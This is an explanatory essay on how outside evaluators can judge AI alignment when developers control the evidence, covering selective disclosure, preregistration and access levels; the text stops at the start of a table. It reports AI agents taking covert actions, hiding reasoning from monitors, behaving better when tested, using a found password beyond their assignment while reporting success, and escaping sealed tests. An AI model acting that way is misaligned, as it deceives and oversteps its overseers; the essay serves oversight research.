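# Assessing AI alignment when the developer controls the evidence

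## What an alignment assessment is and who controls its evidence

An alignment assessment is a judgement, based on evidence, of whether an AI system pursues the aims its developer intends and stays within the limits its developer sets. The developer is the company that trains the system, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside that company that tests the system or reviews the company's claims about it.

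The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, including the saved versions of the model, the training records, the logs of the model's work inside the company and the results of internal tests. It therefore has a large say in what the evaluator sees, and often in what the evaluator publishes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that a developer usually grants access through a one-off contract, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They want auditors to examine non-public material and report on it, rather than have developers publish everything, because in their view many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

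### An example claim

"The model is aligned" is too vague to check. A more definite claim, invented for illustration, would be:

"In agentic work this model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 of 1,000 tasks."

In agentic work, a model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. An unauthorised action is one that neither the user nor the developer permitted, such as using a password the model found by chance or leaving a sealed test environment.

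Even this sentence leaves several things unspecified. "This model" could mean any of several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during or after training. The result also depends on the choice of tasks and on the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. The harness affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Any count of unauthorised actions includes only those that somebody noticed.

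### Who is involved

Besides the developers, four parties recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do on their own and reviews developers' safety arguments; it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply it with model access and computing credit.
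- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements, of which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one.
- Regulators and law enforcers, such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of California, can open an inquiry or a lawsuit without first agreeing its scope with the developer.

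### How it differs from a capability test

A capability test examines what a model can do, while an alignment assessment examines what it will try to do. Researchers call the latter the model's propensity, as in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, an essay by a researcher on a UK AISI team. Breaking into a test server once proves that a model has that capability, but no single well-behaved run proves that it will behave well. To support the example claim, an evaluator has to rule out bad behaviour on tasks that nobody has yet run.

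A test can miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. A model that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks has about an 82% chance of completing a 200-task test without taking one (0.999 to the power of 200). If the developer's own agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, they will take about 100 unauthorised actions daily at the same rate.

Misaligned behaviour may also be hidden. OpenAI and Apollo Research built tests for "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These tests simulated future scenarios, so the figures are not rates for everyday work. OpenAI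 warned that rare but serious failures remained. It added that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may have distorted the results, so some of the improvement could be limited to behaviour under observation.

Other behaviour shows up only outside tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, said it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested. OpenAI, for example, found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped more than a hundredfold when they ran in the production ChatGPT set-up, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but it also means that an evaluator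 would have learned little about the agents at work inside OpenAI by testing the production set-up.

A bad result needs interpretation too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may take a harmful action for benign reasons, and that researchers who looked further into worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The agent that used the wrong password may have misread its instructions. A developer can fairly object if an evaluator publishes the incident as misalignment without checking for such an explanation.

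### From the model's behaviour to the reader

Suppose an agent on a long programming task inside the company finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to open a database outside its assignment, finishes the task and reports success. A reader can learn of this only if the model's own record shows it, the developer's tests detect it, the evaluator's access covers it and the terms of publication allow its disclosure.

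The tool log records that the model opened the database. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, may show that the model knew it lacked permission. That text is a signal, an observation that would differ between an aligned and a misaligned system. Signal suppression is the loss of a signal, whether or not anyone intended it. Training alone can cause it. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model can learn to leave out the remark about permission and still open the database.

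*OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes a 2024 passage in which OpenAI gave this danger as a reason for not training policy compliance into the chain of thought. The company wanted to be able to monitor the text, but it also did not want to show users an unaligned chain of thought directly. This choice preserves the signal for the company's own staff and gives the company a reason to keep it from the public. The signal also may not be in the text to begin with. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could hide a misaligned goal simply because it had no need to write the goal out.

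Next, the developer has to notice the problem. A monitor may flag the database access, a later test may reproduce it, or nobody may look. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* reports its author's impression that alignment teams work in a rush and with few resources while a model is in development. It also argues that a developer may have no product reason to search for scheming that is barely visible in the finished model. A problem can also disappear between checkpoints. During its review, METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots, and about the effects of the company's countermeasures. METR knew to ask because it was following up on Anthropic's unredacted documents and written answers, which an evaluator with only the released model would not have had.

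The evaluator works from what the developer hands over. Even if all of it is genuine, the developer may have left out results that would change the conclusion, which is called selective disclosure. In the example, the developer might supply the logs of 5,000 customer tasks but none from the internal set-up in which the agent opened the database. The version tested may also differ from the version on sale. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only the company's word for it.

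An evaluator may not be free to publish what it has seen. Many agreements give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the evaluator's publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

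Evaluators sometimes leave out unflattering claims voluntarily. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it omitted some that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls.

The reader eventually receives a document, which may be a system card or a risk report. In a system card, a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran on it. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are and why. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). If the database incident is not in the document, the reader cannot tell whether the evaluator looked and found nothing or never had the chance to look.

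An evaluator's name can add to the confusion. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early pilots, because it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access that a proper evaluation required. Its summary of a September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 states that it does not assess the model's alignment, as Tom's Guide notes, but a reader who knows only that METR tested the model could easily assume that it does.

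### Why evidence goes missing

Evidence can be missing from an assessment for several reasons, some of them good. Evaluators and critics tend to think first of deliberate concealment, where someone withholds a result because it is unfavourable.

Trade secrecy is one reason to withhold evidence. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's 2025 report and found that the cuts covered details such as how the company filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. METR agreed that rivals could plausibly profit from these details and judged the cuts reasonable on balance. But a few bore on its assessment of the claims, notably an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind the models had grown. Even justified redactions can therefore leave the public with a weaker argument than the evaluator saw.

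Security is another reason to limit access, because every outside party with access is one more place from which information or a model can escape. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that model activity at two outside testing partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries of the test. Apollo's agreement accordingly allows OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Those grounds are broad enough that OpenAI could cite them both when it has a genuine reason to withhold information and when withholding it is merely convenient.

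Evidence can be missing because of haste or the side effects of training, without anyone deciding to withhold it. If nobody kept a log or had time to run a test, there is no document to request. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed considerable grading pressure on chains of thought and a production training run that had trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic published these facts itself, but disclosing them does not restore whatever the training removed from the model's reasoning.

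An outsider usually can't tell why evidence is missing, so it makes sense to ask first how far the missing material could change the conclusion, and to ask about motive separately. If the unseen logs could contain twenty unauthorised actions, the example claim is in doubt even if the developer had an excellent reason to withhold the logs. Under Apollo's terms, which draw a similar distinction, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

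### How the question became pressing

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4 in 2023, but these tests mostly concerned capabilities and safeguards. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, in the review already described, agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

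In February and March 2026, METR extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The resulting report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

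Then agents began to harm outsiders. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of real organisations. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had described seriously harmful scheming as a future risk. The incidents do not by themselves prove scheming, but they gave people who had never used the companies' internal agents a reason to be concerned about them.

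In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for permanent access for independent evaluators and named METR as a suitable candidate, as Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". An outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's is called an embedded evaluator. At the end of September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

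On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

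## Reasoning from evidence that someone else selected

Whatever access the new assessors get, they will reason largely from material that reaches them through a developer. Economists model this situation as a game between a sender, who holds evidence and wants to make a good impression, and a receiver, who has to judge from what the sender shows. In the standard models, the sender cannot forge evidence, so it can mislead only by disclosing evidence selectively.

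### Why silence ought to count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, argued that a sceptical audience can force a sender to disclose everything, a process economists call unravelling. For example, suppose a group of developers have all run the same alignment test, scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally common. Each developer may publish its score or say nothing, and readers assign a silent developer the average score of all the silent developers.

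1. If nobody publishes, readers rate everyone at 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 lose by this, so they publish.
2. The silent developers now hold a 1, a 2 or a 3, and readers rate them at 2. Those with a 3 publish.
3. Only scores of 1 and 2 remain hidden, and readers rate silence at 1.5. Those with a 2 publish.
4. Silence now means a 1, so the worst developers gain nothing by it.

This works only if the results are genuine and publishing them does the developer no harm. Readers must also know that every developer has a result, and they must follow the chain of inference to its end. Publishing can reveal trade secrets, so the condition about harm already fails. The conditions on readers fail too, but an evaluator can do more about those.

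### When readers do not know whether a result exists

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a sender can keep bad news to itself if the audience is unsure whether it has any news. Suppose that only half of the developers ran the test and that readers cannot tell which half. Of every 100 developers, 50 have no result, and on average they would have scored 3. Another 10 scored 1 and 10 scored 2. If these 70 all stay silent, a reader who reasons perfectly will estimate their average score at about 2.6. A developer that scored 3 still publishes, but one that scored 2 does better by staying silent, so the unravelling stops there. Readers cannot distinguish the 20 developers with bad results from the 50 with no result.

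Readers of a system card often have to reason from evidence that the developer selected. If the card has no result for sabotage in long agentic tasks, the developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or it may never have built the test.

The sender may also design the test. Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, models a sender whose testing produces evidence only some of the time and who can pretend it produced none. When testing is unreliable in this way, the sender chooses a pass/fail test, which shows only whether quality is above a threshold. An evaluator who is told only that a model passed should therefore ask for the underlying score and when the developer set the threshold.

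### When readers are not sceptical enough

Even when readers know that evidence exists, many fail to infer that it is probably unfavourable if it is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not been shown, at least without repeated feedback.

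In the example, if readers rate silence at 2.5 even though every developer ran the test, those with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. Their true average is 1.5, so readers overrate them by one point on average. The proviso about feedback also matters, because readers of system cards seldom find out what a developer left out, so they have little chance to learn from the mistake.

Partial disclosure makes the inference harder. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information. They expected that showing one attribute and hiding the other would make receivers more suspicious, but it did not. A developer that publishes a good result on deception and nothing on sabotage may therefore arouse less suspicion than it fears.

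### Choosing from a large pool

A developer with many results can mislead without leaving an obvious gap. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) builds on Milgrom's work to study a sender who sees N results and can show at most K of them. The results are genuine but noisy, so a bad product sometimes yields a good one. In the equilibrium the paper examines, the sender shows its K best results. If K equals N, the sender can hide a bad result only by leaving a slot empty, which a sceptical receiver will notice. If N is much larger than K, it can fill every slot with good results. With K fixed, how much the receiver can learn eventually falls to zero as N grows. It may rise at first, because a larger pool also gives the sender more room to convey the truth.

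Farina and her co-authors tested this in the laboratory with K set at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. When senders had more evidence than they could show, they mostly switched from concealing evidence to selecting it. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", held back flattering evidence when the truth was unflattering. Receivers became more sceptical as N rose but remained too optimistic in every version of the game. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common.

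The experimenters told the participants N, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. They did this to separate errors of reasoning from wrong beliefs about the size of the pool. They note that in many real settings only the sender knows N.

### One pass out of ten

A small calculation shows how much N matters. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is aligned. An aligned model passes a given test with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.2. (These figures are hypothetical, and for a real alignment test nobody knows them with any precision.)

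Suppose an aligned model has a 0.9 probability of passing a test and a misaligned model has a 0.2 probability. If the evaluator chooses that one test in advance and the model passes, the odds that it is aligned rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Even odds become 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%.

Now suppose the developer runs ten such tests, shows one pass and does not mention the other nine. The relevant comparison is now how likely each kind of model is to pass at least one test in ten. A misaligned model fails all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so it passes at least one with probability 0.89. An aligned model is practically certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.12, which moves even odds of alignment to a probability of about 53%. The evaluator may receive an identical document whether the developer ran one test or ten.

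| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a misaligned model passes at least one | Probability of alignment after seeing one selected pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 50% |

An evaluator who thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one test or ten should put the probability of alignment at about 63%. Seeing all ten results would help the evaluator far more than seeing any single pass, because an aligned model passes nine of the ten tests on average and a misaligned model passes two. Six passes out of ten would put the probability of alignment at about 67%, and five would put it at about 5%.

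The calculation assumes that, for a model of a given kind, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. Real tests often overlap, though. If the ten tests were one test with slightly reworded prompts, the model would tend to pass or fail them all together. In the extreme case, they would amount to a single test, and the pass would again give a probability of 82%. A developer can therefore fairly object that its ten runs were near-duplicates, but it needs the other nine results to show this.

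Choosing among checkpoints differs from choosing among tests. Suppose that training left each of ten checkpoints aligned or misaligned independently, at even odds, and that the developer tests each one once and releases one that passed. The probability that the released checkpoint is aligned is still 82%, because the pass is evidence about that particular checkpoint. If instead all ten inherited the same disposition from the same training, the developer has in effect tested one model ten times, and the probability is again 53%. An evaluator usually will not know which case is closer to the truth, but a fresh test of the released checkpoint helps in both. If the evaluator fixes that test in advance and the checkpoint passes, the 53% rises to about 83%.

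### Antidepressant trials on file and in print

Selective publication is unusually well documented in medicine, because US drug companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved. Researchers can compare the FDA's list with the trials published in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs.

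The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and three were published without conveying one. A reader relying on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials, journals had rejected them, or both.

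A complete count of trials would have exposed the 22 missing ones but not the 11 recast ones, which were in print. To catch those, a reader would have had to know which outcome each trial was originally designed to measure. An alignment assessment therefore needs both complete counts and advance registration of the main measure.

Journals began requiring trials to be registered in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. In a 2022 update of the earlier study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%) were published in a form consistent with the FDA's view. For the older drugs, only 11% of negative trials were, by the update's count. Published results overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

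This is encouraging, but the study cannot show that the new rules caused the improvement, because the sample was small and the newer trials were typically three times as large as the older ones. Gaps also remain. All five unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone, were negative. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of them, so they would have been much harder to find without the FDA's files. A reader of a system card generally has no second record to compare it with.

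### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena raised the same problem in AI testing. On this public site, now called Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into scores. The scores measure users' preferences and provide little evidence about alignment, but how companies obtained them is relevant.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and could keep the scores they disliked off the public ranking. The paper counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images.

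Each score reflects both a model's skill and luck in the votes, so a company that tests two or more variants and keeps only the highest score will, on average, overstate its model's skill. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

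Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected margin of error, which was true, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points. But a company that may keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that margin, so the reply does not answer the objection. Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The paper's simulations give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

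Arena also denied that it had favoured anyone or kept its policy secret. It said that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models, and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Its operators defended the practice itself in a statement quoted by The Decoder, writing that if such testing helps models to suit millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable where the variants really differ and the company releases the best one, but it does not justify the part of the score that came from luck. The critics also had a stake in the argument, because several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

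Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for instance to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026), companies may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. However, Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from comparison. The new votes correct for luck in the winning variant's score, but the public still does not learn how many variants scored worse.

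### Altering a model and choosing a model

An evaluator who looks for tampering may miss selection. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a convenient answer from a predictive model, such as one that decides on loans. In hard manipulation, someone trains a model normally and then edits its internal numbers to change a particular decision. In soft manipulation, someone trains many good models of about equal accuracy and presents the one that gives the answer they want, without editing it. A coding agent told to optimise some measure could carry out the same search without any person intending to deceive.

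Hard manipulation is more powerful than soft manipulation. On four standard datasets, the researchers could use it to reverse the decision on any individual they scored, with one exception, while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. With soft manipulation, and accuracy held to within 1% of a reference model, they could find a model that reversed the decision for 12.8% of home-equity credit applicants, 38.4% of criminal defendants and 48.5% of applicants in a small German credit dataset. When the models also had to pass several checks, such as calibration and equal treatment of groups, these shares fell to 9.3%, 22.9% and 35.0%.

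Their analysis of what an auditor would detect bears most directly on alignment assessments:

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, plus the chance to query the model | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, plus training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| The above, plus a preregistered plan | Detected | Detected |

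Documentation can be true and still not show why the developer chose one model over others. It describes how the developer built the model it kept and leaves out the ones it discarded, so an auditor who reruns the disclosed code will get the same model and find nothing wrong. A phrase such as "we compared several configurations" is true whether the developer compared them for accuracy or for a convenient result. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models and found that every sector required some documentation but none required preregistration.

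Their experiments used small models that work on tables of data, so they could fit more than 2,000 per dataset. No company can train 2,000 large language models from scratch to find one that gives a favourable result. But it can easily vary the checkpoint, the harness, the last stages of training and the model's standing instructions, any of which may change how often the model takes an unauthorised action. No one has measured how much room this leaves for selection in alignment tests.

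### What to fix before the results arrive

The evaluator should first write down the claim and the result that would overturn it. In the earlier example, the claim was that a model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 of 1,000 agentic tasks. Suppose the evaluator plans to run 3,000 tasks and treats them as independent. A model that just misses the claim, with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, would complete all of them without an incident about 5% of the time, so zero incidents would be good support for the claim. The same model would have seven or more incidents only about 3% of the time, so seven or more could count as overturning the claim. One to six incidents would leave the claim undecided, and the evaluator should commit in advance to reporting that result as undecided.

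Without a fixed number of tasks, a much worse model can look good. A model that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 100 tasks, ten times the limit in the claim, has a 13% chance of completing a batch of 200 tasks cleanly. If the developer runs ten batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 76%.

Next, the evaluator registers the tests by depositing a dated plan before anyone has seen a result. The plan should identify the checkpoint and the harness, the tasks or the rule for drawing them, the scoring method, the number of runs and the conditions for stopping early. Publishing the tasks could spoil them by letting them into training data, so the evaluator can keep the plan confidential and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that later lets anyone confirm the plan has not changed.

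Finally, the evaluator asks for complete counts:

- all runs of the registered tests, including those that crashed or that somebody restarted;
- all checkpoints and configurations that the developer tested, and how they relate to the one it is releasing;
- all alignment evaluations that the developer began and abandoned, with the date and the reason;
- all changes to the scoring after the first results came in.

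Developers can fairly object to parts of this list. Many abandoned evaluations are broken prototypes, and a test that failed because of a bug is no evidence of misalignment. That is why the list includes the reasons for abandoning them, which the evaluator can check in a few cases. The number of checkpoints might also tell a rival something about how the company trains, but a count reveals much less than the material itself. A developer can state that it ran 14 evaluations without describing any of them, and in the example above, changing the count from one test to ten moved the evaluator from 82% to 53%. If the developer won't give a count, the evaluator can work out the conclusion for several plausible counts and report how quickly it weakens.

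Farina and colleagues conclude that rules that only require a set number of results are largely ineffective when there are many results to choose from, because whoever presents the evidence already shows as many as they have room for. If a law required three alignment results per model, developers would probably choose three favorable ones.

### What preregistration cannot fix

A developer that has privately run ten tests can register a plan for the one it knows its model will pass, and the plan's accurate date then doesn't show that the test was chosen before its result was known. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing the tasks itself, or by registering the plan before the developer finishes training the checkpoint. The evaluator still depends on the developer for an honest count of earlier tests, and can check that count only by sampling the developer's logs. If the developer redacts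 the count from the published report, readers have to guess how many tests were run.

Preregistration also suits a single analysis better than a product that changes every few weeks. Chou and her co-authors point out that the goals and measures for a deployed model may change unpredictably. They recommend that companies keep dated versions so that anyone who disputes a decision can examine the model that made it. In an alignment assessment, a registered result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a later version needs at least some new tests.

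Registering a plan in advance does not improve a poor test. If the model behaves well on all ten registered tasks because it recognises them as tests, the evaluator's record will be complete and honest, but the passes will be uninformative. The most important finding may also lie outside the plan. METR's question to Anthropic about a deceptive persona in early snapshots came from reading the company's documents, and an evaluator who kept strictly to a list of tests might not have asked it. Evaluators should follow up such leads and publish what they find, marked as unplanned.

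Full visibility of tests may discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) models someone who tests a product and needs approval from a decision maker with a higher standard. If the decision maker can observe all the tests, the tester may stop early for strategic reasons, even when further tests could benefit both. In a later version about a product of uncertain safety, Herresthal (2022) finds that hidden testing can leave both sides better off under some conditions. A developer that must account for every alignment test might likewise run fewer, and it could drop the exploratory tests most likely to reveal something new. A registered plan can limit this by setting a minimum number of tests that the developer must complete. For exploratory work beyond that minimum, an evaluator might accept a confidential count of tests with brief reasons, so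 that the developer does not have to publish every failed experiment.

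## Deciding how much access the assessment needs

An evaluator can register only the tests that its access allows. An evaluator that sees only the agent's final messages will count a task as a success even when the agent used a password it found to open a database outside its assignment.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how much of the system it exposes. With black-box access, an evaluator chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access exposes the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers everything else the developer knows, such as training data, documents and internal test results.

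### Outputs, token probabilities and reasoning

A model's outputs are enough to show that a behaviour exists and to estimate how often it occurs on the tasks tested. For an agent, these outputs must include tool calls as well as messages. Outputs do not show why the model acted as it did, and they provide little evidence of how it would act on untested inputs. Black-box testing is therefore unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a behaviour on.

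A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can measure a rare choice without waiting for it to happen. Suppose that, on finding the password, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of typing the command that opens the database. An evaluator who replays that moment 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the command, but one who multiplies the probabilities of the command's tokens gets 0.001 directly. This probability applies only after that exact text, including any reasoning the model had already written, so it isn't the rate for whole tasks.

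The full chain of thought can help an evaluator judge intent, such as whether the agent misread its instructions or knowingly ignored them, and whether a model that failed a task was unable or unwilling to do it. How much it reveals depends on the model. In an experiment from *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical questions. When the agent used only black-box tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's reasoning openly relied on the bias when the model gave a biased answer. An evaluator may therefore learn much more from the chain of thought of a model that writes its reasons down than from that of a model that doesn't.

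### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Evaluators can train a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies lying. Activations can also help evaluators tell whether a model treats a situation as a test, even when it never writes this down. A probe alone does not show that the pattern affects the model's behaviour. To test that, evaluators have to alter the activations, which researchers call steering, and see whether the behaviour changes.

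With the weights, an evaluator can do all of this and can also calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad action. That makes the search for hidden triggers much more efficient. But the evaluator seldom needs a copy of the weights. Casper and his co-authors describe "de facto white-box access", in which an evaluator can run any computation on the model but cannot copy it. In their overview, this permits every technique that full white-box access does, apart from copying. With either kind of access, the evaluator still can't tell how the model behaves inside the company's own harness, or how training produced that behavior.

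Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities or tendencies that safety training has hidden. If the model then misbehaves, the evaluator has to show that the new training revealed the tendency rather than created it, for instance by giving a comparable model the same training. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the fine-tuned model's rate of unauthorised actions can't be assumed to match the released model's.

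### Versions without safeguards, training data and internal documents

Developers often surround a model with filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and train it to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator can test a version without these safeguards to find out whether good behaviour comes from the model or from the safeguards. If a filter stops the agent every time it tries to open the database, the released product will pass the test, but an internal agent that runs without the filter may not. The evaluator also needs access to the released version to see how the product behaves for customers.

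Training data can show whether the developer taught or rewarded the behaviour, and whether the test tasks had leaked into training. It doesn't show what the model learned from the data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no leading company that had given evaluators more than a general outline of its training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

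Internal documents and logs are the only direct evidence of how often a developer's own agents have taken unauthorised actions. In early 2026, METR obtained non-public information about how four developers use their models internally for its review of them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A developer unwilling to share documents can still answer yes-or-no questions. Charnock and his co-authors note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an answer reveals very little, but the evaluator cannot check it.

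### Time

Suppose the evaluator has registered 3,000 agentic tasks that take two hours each, and the developer lets it run 25 at once. The runs will take 240 hours, or ten days without a break, and reading the transcripts will take more time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

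Developers have reasons to keep the period short. Their staff must support the evaluator, and the release may have to wait. If the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the version the evaluator tested may also differ from the one it releases.

### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". In January 2026, Charnock and his co-authors proposed three levels of access, each including the one before, and matched them to three standards in the Code.

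| Level and matching standard | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
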